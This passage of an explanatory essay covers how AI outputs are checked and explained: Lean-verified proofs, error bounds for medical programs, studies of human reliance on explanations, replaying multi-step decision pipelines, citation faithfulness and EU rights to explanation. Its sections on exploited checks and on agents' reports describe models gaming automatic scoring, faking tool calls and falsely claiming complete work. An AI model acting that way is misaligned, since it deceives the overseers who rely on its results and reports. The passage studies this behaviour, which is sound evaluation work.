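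Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between a written proof and its Lean code in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 more on formalising and verifying it. At one point the written proof bounds a function and its derivatives using another function, and needs four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which is a stronger assumption, so it proves less than the paper claims. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different method.

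Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate, because Lean has never checked that estimate.

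Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. Their argument concerns all possible texts, so experts can still compare one paper with one Lean file. Bastounis and colleagues did this but found it very slow.

Since October, two groups have checked formal statements as well as proofs. One was a committee of five outside physicists that OpenAI asked to assess a result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The result covers the first half of another famous problem, namely whether the theory has a sound mathematical foundation. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists compared about a million lines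 of Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Of the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released, the committee said, "we do not claim to fully understand".

Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on a single line, a much stronger claim than the result about 7/8. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within a day. They ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checkers on an inert copy, so that malicious code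 in the original files could not interfere.

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. If the certification holds up, the theorem is about as well justified as a theorem can be, even though no one fully understands it yet.

### When the only evidence is a track record

Most answers have no certificate that proves them correct. When a program diagnoses pneumonia, a doctor cannot derive the diagnosis from axioms, and she may have to decide before the culture results are back. She can still check how often the program has been right about similar patients.

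Alex John London defends this kind of evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Babic and colleagues, he points to drugs that doctors trust without fully knowing how they work. He adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so carefully showing that something works should count for more than explaining why it should work.

A heart drug trial from around 1990 shows that persuasive reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress such heartbeats. The drugs did suppress them, but in the trial 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

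Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the argument a philosophical basis in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a person can justifiably believe an output if the process that produced it usually gives correct outputs. The evidence they look for includes tests of the program, checks on whether its results hold when its assumptions change, its past successes and failures, and the expertise of the people who built it. They add that a doctor who acts on a reliable output also needs a normative justification for the action.

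A clean record supports a definite limit on the error rate. Suppose a hospital tries a program on 300 patients, later establishes each diagnosis by other means, and finds no errors. If the program's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A program that errs 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of making no errors in 300 trials. A higher error rate would make that record even less likely, so the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians approximate this limit with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

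The calculation is easy to misuse. If the 300 images came from 100 patients with three images each, a program that was right about a patient's first image would probably be right about the other two. The record would then provide little more evidence than 100 trials, and the limit would be nearer 3%. The limit also applies only to the group as a whole. If only 15 of the 300 patients were children, the record for children alone would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%.

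The limit also does not cover patients unlike those in the trial. Suppose 5% of next year's patients come from a clinic with a different scanner, and the program is wrong about 30% of them but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. More trials with the old scanner would not have revealed the 30% error rate.

Even a perfect record at one task may not justify using a program for another. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that models predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A trial on similar patients would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma, who were less likely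 to die only because they were treated urgently.

### What people do with the reasons they see

If a program is wrong about one patient in twenty, someone has to identify which one. Many organisations leave this to the person who receives the answer, and show her the program's reasons to help her catch errors. Experiments suggest that seeing the reasons often makes her less likely to notice when the program is wrong.

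Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues asked about 1,600 people to classify reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), they report that explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only how confident the system was.

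In five experiments with 731 participants, Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help people reject an AI system's wrong suggestions. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI system suggested one. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted, so they could follow it and notice if it ran through a wall. On hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. On easy mazes it made no clear difference, probably because people could already check the suggestion themselves. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

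Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the earlier experiment with Bansal, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people make better decisions than they or the system would make alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. The highlighted route is close to a certificate, since anyone who can trace it to the exit has proved that it works. A list of the words that most influenced a classifier may be perfectly faithful and still give the reader no way to tell whether the classifier was right.

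The claim that explanations help people catch errors only by letting them verify the answer could easily become true by definition, if every explanation that helped counted as letting them verify. Before deploying a system, it is more useful to ask whether a person can confirm or refute the answer with the explanation faster than she could work it out herself. On many tasks she cannot. For example, checking that a summary of a long report leaves out nothing important requires reading the report.

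Language models make the problem worse, because they can argue well for either side. Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues had 80 people judge whether factual claims were true, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Some saw only the claim. Others also saw passages from Wikipedia, or an explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false. The share of correct judgements was roughly as follows:

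| What people saw | All claims | Claims that ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 35% |

Over all the claims, the explanations seem as good as the passages, and people read them faster. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than people who had no help. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, they did better on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but worse on those it had got right.

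Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested newer ways of presenting a language model's answers in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit Fok and Weld's claim, since readers can check a source and a contradiction is a visible sign of error. But developers can't count on the explanations for wrong answers to contain contradictions, and better models will probably produce fewer of them.

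A hospital could therefore show its doctors whatever lets them check an answer fastest, such as the line in the patient's notes or the dose calculation, and leave out the paragraph arguing for the answer. To test this, it can mix some answers it knows are wrong into a training exercise and count how many the doctors accept.

### Values and exploited checks

A check can establish that an answer meets a standard, but somebody has to choose the standard. Suppose a hospital asks a program for a nurses' rota with as few night shifts as possible. The program could supply a certificate that no rota within the rules has fewer, perhaps by showing that each night needs four nurses and that the rota uses exactly four. The certificate cannot prove that minimizing the total number of night shifts matters more than sharing them equally. If one nurse works most of the nights, the rota is still optimal by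 the hospital's standard, so her complaint is about the standard the hospital chose.

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a system may pass a check without achieving it. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, relying partly on automatic scoring to judge success. In June 2026, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust, because the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting them.

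How an evaluator counts passes obtained by an exploit can greatly change a model's success rate. For example, if a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by an exploit, its success rate is 70% when the exploits count as successes, 50% when they count as failures, and 62.5% (50 of 80) when the evaluator discards those 20 tasks. None of these rates is obviously right, because nobody knows how many of the 20 tasks the model could have passed without the exploit.

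In June 2025, METR counted how often an earlier OpenAI model, o3, exploited the scoring of its tasks. It did so in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks. In one case, METR asked it to make a program faster. The scoring program had already calculated the correct output, and o3 wrote code that found this output in memory and returned it.

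A model trained to win people's approval can learn to get wrong answers past them. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win the approval of evaluators, a common way to make models more helpful. The models became no better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes to check each answer accepted a larger share of the wrong ones than before. That share rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 on programming problems. Some of the programs had become harder to read and passed the simple tests that people were likely to try.

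The certificate for 21 cannot be exploited in this way, because passing the check proves that the answer is correct. A program that passes twenty tests may still fail on the next input, and a model that can see the tests may write a program that works only on those twenty inputs. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests inaccessible to the model, and by reading a sample of the attempts that passed as well as those that failed.

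## Accounting for an answer produced by several systems in sequence

Organisations often pass a case through several programs and people, each working from the previous one's output. Someone who can explain each step separately may still be unable to account for the result.

In an invented example, Nadia asks a public agency for help with her rent. The agency pays people whose monthly income, after childcare costs, is below €1,500. Her claim goes through five steps:

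1. A text-recognition program turns a photograph of her payslip into text. It misreads her income of €1,310 as €1,810.
2. A retrieval program searches the agency's handbook and returns passages on the income limit, childcare costs and students.
3. A language model reads the text and the passages, writes a short assessment, and gives a score of 0.55 for how likely she is to qualify. She has a child in nursery, but her form doesn't give the cost.
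4. A threshold rule proposes refusal for any score below 0.60.
5. A caseworker reads the assessment and the score, but not the payslip, and confirms the refusal.

The agency could explain each step accurately. The photograph was blurred, so the 3 looked like an 8. The passages matched the wording of the claim. The score was middling because Nadia's income seemed too high but her childcare costs might bring it below the limit. Under the rule, a score of 0.55 led to a proposed refusal because it was below 0.60. The caseworker agreed because the assessment was well argued.

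These explanations do not show which steps affected the refusal. The model may have ignored the passage on students, in which case the reasons for retrieving it do not help explain the refusal. The misread income reached the model as clean typed text, with no sign that it might be wrong. If the threshold had still been 0.50, as it was a month earlier, the rule would have proposed payment despite the error.

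The choice of threshold can affect more claims than the choice of model. Suppose 200 of this month's 1,000 claims score between 0.50 and 0.60. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would turn all 200 into proposed refusals, while switching to a newer model might change only 40 proposals.

### How errors travel and add up

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an early error that a later step misinterprets. A contract set a deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with 90 days and $5,000 struck through. The text-recognition software kept every character but dropped the strikethrough, so the language model received "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model attributed the confusion to drafting errors in the contract.

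Researchers tested ten text-recognition programs on 570 documents, most of them difficult. The programs averaged 82.9% accuracy where formatting carried meaning, but a language model working from their text answered only about 53% of questions correctly. On watermarked pages, the programs scored 80.5% and the model answered 90.2% of questions correctly, probably because it could fill the gaps from context. A step's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors affect the final answer.

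If each of Nadia's five steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 23% of claims would then contain at least one error. Errors are rarely independent, since a bad photograph or an unusual family situation can cause errors at several steps. The share of claims with at least one error would be 5% if all the errors fell on the same claims, and 25% if no two errors fell on the same claim.

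The share of correct results may be higher, because some errors make no difference and a caseworker may catch others. It may be lower if the agency tested each step on error-free inputs. A model that gets 95% of correctly transcribed claims right can still reach the wrong answer about Nadia by reasoning correctly from the mistranscribed €1,810.

### What to record at each step

To find out which steps mattered, an investigator needs a provenance record. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording the whole chain of inputs, decisions and effects across connected systems, including choices that people made when designing them. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds the parties that supplied or received the data, the system's configuration, and the business process around it. For Nadia's claim, the record might look like this:

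| Step | Input | Version and settings | Output | Human changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | The original photograph | Program version, language setting | The full text, with an income of €1,810 | None |
| Retrieval | The text and the search query | Handbook edition, number of passages to return | The three passages | None |
| Language model | The exact prompt, including the text and passages | Model version, instructions, temperature, random seed | The assessment and the score of 0.55 | None |
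| Threshold | 0.55 | Refuse below 0.60, with the date and the official who approved it | Proposal to refuse | None |
| Caseworker | Everything her screen showed | Staff guidance in force that day | Refusal | Confirmed without edits |

The agency should store copies rather than links, because a handbook page may change after the decision. The last column is needed because, if a clerk had retyped the income incorrectly and the agency kept only the final text, an investigator would blame the program for the clerk's error. The record contains a lot of private information, so the agency also has to limit who can read it and how long to keep it.

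### Replaying the case and replacing one output

With this record, an investigator can replay the claim:

1. Restore the recorded inputs, versions and settings, and run the steps with nothing changed. Compare every intermediate output with the record, not just the final result.
2. Repeat the unchanged run to see how much the result varies by chance.
3. Replace one step's output with a corrected version or a reasonable alternative, and run only the later steps.
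4. Compare the results with those of the unchanged runs.
5. Put the original output back before testing another step. Afterwards, test replacements in combination.

If the model gives the same score whenever it receives the same input, the results for Nadia might be:

| Change | Income used | Score | Threshold | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,810 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Correct the income | €1,310 | 0.93 | 0.60 | Pay |
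| Remove the passage on students | €1,810 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Restore last month's threshold | €1,810 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Pay |

The refusal depended on both the misread income and the new threshold. The replay cannot show that one was a mistake and the other a policy, because that requires knowing what each step was supposed to do. The caseworker might also have changed the outcome. Because she can't forget the case and decide it afresh, the agency can give the file, with the payslip attached, to a colleague who hasn't seen it.

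Researchers define the step responsible for a failure in different ways. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In Nadia's case, that step is the caseworker's confirmation, because until then someone could still have asked for the payslip. An engineer who wants to prevent the next misreading would start with the text-recognition program instead.

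Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used component replacement on a system that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed the objects it detected, another wrote possible captions from the list without access to the photograph, and a third picked the best caption. People corrected one component's output at a time, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Correcting the object list improved the system by 18%, correcting the possible captions by 3%, and correcting the choice of caption by 27%. The designers had expected the object detector to matter most.

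Correcting a component could also make the result worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the caption writer mentioned a person instead, because it rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely. Nushi and colleagues also warn that when two components are entangled, correcting only one may not help, even if correcting both helps a great deal. If the retrieval program had also returned an outdated income limit of €1,200, correcting Nadia's income alone might not have changed the refusal, which would have made the misreading look harmless.

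A less demanding method is to have a language model read the log and name the faulty step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this on failures from 127 systems made of several cooperating models. The best method for naming the responsible model was right 53.5% of the time, but only 14.2% of attempts to name the exact step succeeded. Newer models may do better, but testing their answers would still require a replay.

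### When a model changes or its output varies

If the supplier withdraws the version of the language model that scored Nadia's claim, the agency can't find out how that version would have scored her correct income. It can still rerun the text recognition and apply another threshold to the recorded score of 0.55. It can also run a newer model on the correct income, but this shows what the agency would decide now, not what caused the earlier refusal.

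Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that an unchanged model on a supplier's servers can give different outputs for the same input even with the temperature set to 0, because the arithmetic depends on how the servers group requests. An open model running alone on the agency's own computer with a fixed random seed can reproduce its outputs exactly.

When outputs vary between runs, the agency can estimate only how likely each result was. Suppose it runs the model and the threshold 100 times with each income. The misread income leads to a proposal to pay in 30 runs, and the correct income in 97. Correcting the error therefore raises the estimated chance of payment by 67 percentage points. Nobody can establish whether the agency would have paid Nadia that day if it had read her income correctly.

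In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use this subtraction to test how well models diagnose failures. They restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the original model continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of a "placebo", in which the model continues from its original action. On 62 failures in simulated office work, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not fix the original cause. A careful caseworker, for example, could have saved Nadia's claim without changing the text-recognition program.

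A replay can also look exact when it isn't. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in a simulated set of apps, without calling a language model again. Using the declared settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results in 42 cases. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the additional cases had differed only in the wording of messages about expired logins. But in four cases the printed output and test results had matched while the database contents differed.

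Some tasks can't be rerun, for instance because a website has changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) handles browsing tasks by asking a language model to predict what would have happened in a rerun. That prediction may be useful, but it is a guess and needs its own evidence.

### Correct and faithful citations

The model's assessment of Nadia's claim cites the handbook for the €1,500 limit. The citation is correct if the passage gives that limit, but it is faithful only if the passage helped to produce the sentence stating the limit. If the model had learned the limit in training, it could have written that sentence from memory and then attached a matching passage. The citation would still justify the sentence, but it would be a rationalisation if presented as an account of where the sentence came from.

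A caseworker can confirm the limit just by reading the passage. When the agency raises the limit to €1,650, a model that relies on its memory rather than the passage may still write €1,500.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this behaviour post-rationalization. They define a faithful citation as one whose source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and causally affected it. Requiring support is debatable, since a model may cite a passage that it used but misread.

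Researchers tested Command R+, which its developer had trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages each. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, usually two to four words or word fragments, to the end of another passage and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage supports nothing, so a model that cites the passage is probably matching words. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

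Wallat and colleagues' 57% figure describes one model's response to planted phrases, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) nevertheless reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised, and Wallat and colleagues word their own summary similarly.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of that answer into a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

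When they planted words in retrieved but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set about other web pages. The control mattered most for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited these in 79% to 90% of answers after the planting, but in 100% before it, by construction. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% may include citations that the planted words did not cause.

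Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one set. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on which passage the model cited.

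They acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the altered passage does contain the words. The test shows that wording can change which passage the model cites, but not that the original citation was unfaithful.

A more direct test is to remove the cited passage. *The Deterministic Horizon* compares the probability of a statement with and without the document:

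effect of document = P(statement with document) − P(statement without it)

If the model gives the €1,500 limit in 98% of runs with the handbook passage and 95% without it, the passage raises the rate by only three percentage points. If it gives the rule on childcare costs in 90% of runs with the passage and 10% without it, the citation for that rule is much more likely to be faithful. The test can miss a passage's influence when another passage contains the same fact, because either one is enough to produce the answer.

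Systems that search the web now rarely invent sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1% to 2% of citations were hallucinated. But *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) notes that a working link to a page on the right topic can still fail to support the claim. When several models write a report together, an error may arise at any stage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore distinguishes sentences that go beyond what earlier models supplied from sentences that only lost their citations along the way.

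A list of citations can also leave out sources that the system used. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measures this by subtracting the number of cited pages from the number of relevant pages the system visited. Visiting a page doesn't prove it affected the answer, so this difference isn't a count of the sources the model relied on without credit, but it does show where to apply the removal test.

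### Agents and their reports of their own work

The agency might replace its fixed sequence with an agent, a language model that chooses its own next step and uses tools such as search or a command line. The provenance record then has to list the steps the agent took, because nobody knew them beforehand. Small error rates also matter more. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged 66 steps. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each of 66 independent steps gets all of them right only about half the time.

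An agent's log can show that it opened a file or ran a command, and what came back, but not that it used what it read. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which examined 20,574 programming sessions, warns that agents may act outside the chat log, so an action missing from the log may still have happened. The log is trustworthy only if the agent can't alter it. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

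Most people read the agent's summary instead of the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared the two. They asked agents running twelve models to review collections of files, such as a set of proofs or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. The final reports of those 774 runs were as follows:

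| What the report conveyed about coverage | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The false claims could have hidden real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but agents whose reviews were still incomplete were no more honest about it. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

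In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the successful health check was for the old version. A log that showed only "tests passed" or "healthy" would seem to confirm both reports, so the log needs to record the version and location for each result.

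Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors to check each claim against the log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find them. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which reports to examine, though it would miss about one bad claim in eight.

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a study in which research agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Without that selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader therefore needs to know the number of attempts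 as well as the best result.

### The model's output and the agency's decision

Suppose an investigator obtains a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's score for Nadia. It attributes the 0.55 to an income of €1,810 and unknown childcare costs. This explains the model's output, but it was the agency that refused her claim, and its decision also depended on the accuracy of the text recognition, the threshold and the caseworker's confirmation.

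Some of the causes were decisions people made outside the programs. Somebody at the agency decided to treat a score of 0.55 as grounds for refusal, when the agency could have asked Nadia what she paid for childcare. Somebody raised the threshold, perhaps to reduce overpayments. The screen's designer showed the caseworker a fluent assessment but not the payslip, and a manager may have set a target that left her two minutes per claim. A log of the five steps would record the effects of these choices but not the reasons for them, much as MYCIN's traces omitted the reasons for its rules.

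The boundary is harder to draw when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, as in the European ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. The bank or agency using the score may have no access to the supplier's record, and the supplier may not know the threshold for refusal. Each can then explain its own part accurately, but neither can explain the refusal. To avoid this, the bank or agency can require its suppliers, by contract, to keep their part of the provenance record and make old versions available for replays.

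The caseworker's signature does not show that she made the decision. If she confirms 990 of 1,000 proposals, the proposals may be very good or she may be approving whatever appears on the screen. The agency can have other caseworkers decide a sample of the same claims from the original documents, without seeing the score or the assessment. If they disagree with many of the refusals she confirmed, the software probably influenced those refusals more than her signature suggests.

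## Giving reasons to the person affected

The agency that refused Nadia help with her rent still has to tell her why. It could send her the score of 0.55, the language model's well-argued assessment, or a letter about the misread payslip and the new threshold, once somebody has replayed her claim. Only the letter would help her get the mistake corrected. European and American laws give people in her position some right to reasons, which varies with how much of the decision a program made and whether the decision concerned credit, a public benefit or something else.

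### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a program makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

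The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. If the company was describing a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, it had given her a rationalisation.

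CK spent years seeking a better answer. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have had to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

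The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but the company cannot refuse to explain just because its system is complex. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling CK how far different data would have changed the result. She could probably use that, but a single counterfactual can leave out an easier change, as it could for Anna under the AND model. A counterfactual also need not reveal which principles the company applied, so it fits the Court's own definition only loosely.

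The word "actually" makes this a right to a faithful explanation. The company must explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including any difference between that assessment and the favourable result it sent CK. The Court gave her less help in checking that explanation. She can see her personal data and have errors corrected, but the judgment does not give her a right to the comparison scores the expert wanted.

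A company that regards the information as a trade secret, or as revealing other people's data, has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge can therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation even when CK cannot. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not permit a general exclusion. American courts have been more protective of secrecy. Górski notes that they allowed the workings of COMPAS to stay secret as long as the judge had separate grounds for the decision.

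The judgment does not require the company to show that its principles are good, so people have a right to an explanation but not to a justification. The Court tied this right to the right to contest the decision, which people cannot properly exercise without understanding the reasons for it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court still has to decide CK's dispute.

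### When one company scores and another decides

Tajouri and colleagues describe fully automated decisions as relatively rare, because most systems only make recommendations. An organisation could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision, or by buying its scores from someone else.

The Court of Justice ruled on scores bought from another company in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise only the bank would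 have owed the applicant an explanation, and it did not know the method. The judgment settled who has to explain, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later settled what the explanation must contain, but neither ruling requires a justification.

An employee's signature does not necessarily make a decision human, because European data protection authorities discount token human involvement. If Nadia's caseworker confirms whatever appears on the screen, Nadia has a good argument that the software made the decision. The rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect.

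### Loans, benefits and the AI Act

For loans, a more specific law removes some of this uncertainty. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision. Member states must apply the directive through national law from 20 November 2026. Applicants can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the bank to review the decision.

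This too is a right to an explanation, but the review also involves some justification, because an employee who upholds a refusal needs grounds for doing so. Article 18(3), which Górski quotes, sets a standard for those grounds. The bank must use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and only what is necessary and proportionate for the loan. An applicant who learns that her brand of phone counted against her can object that the bank should not have considered it.

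Nadia applied for a benefit, so her case falls under the EU's AI Act. Its Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The decision does not have to be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where no other EU law provides this right, so Górski expects the Consumer Credit Directive to govern loans.

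Describing the role of the system is a form of explanation. Stating the "main elements of the decision" may also involve some justification, because it would be hard to state those elements of Nadia's refusal without mentioning the €1,500 limit and the income the agency compared with it. Article 86 thus comes closer than the other European provisions to requiring both an explanation and a justification, though it does not require the agency to defend the limit itself.

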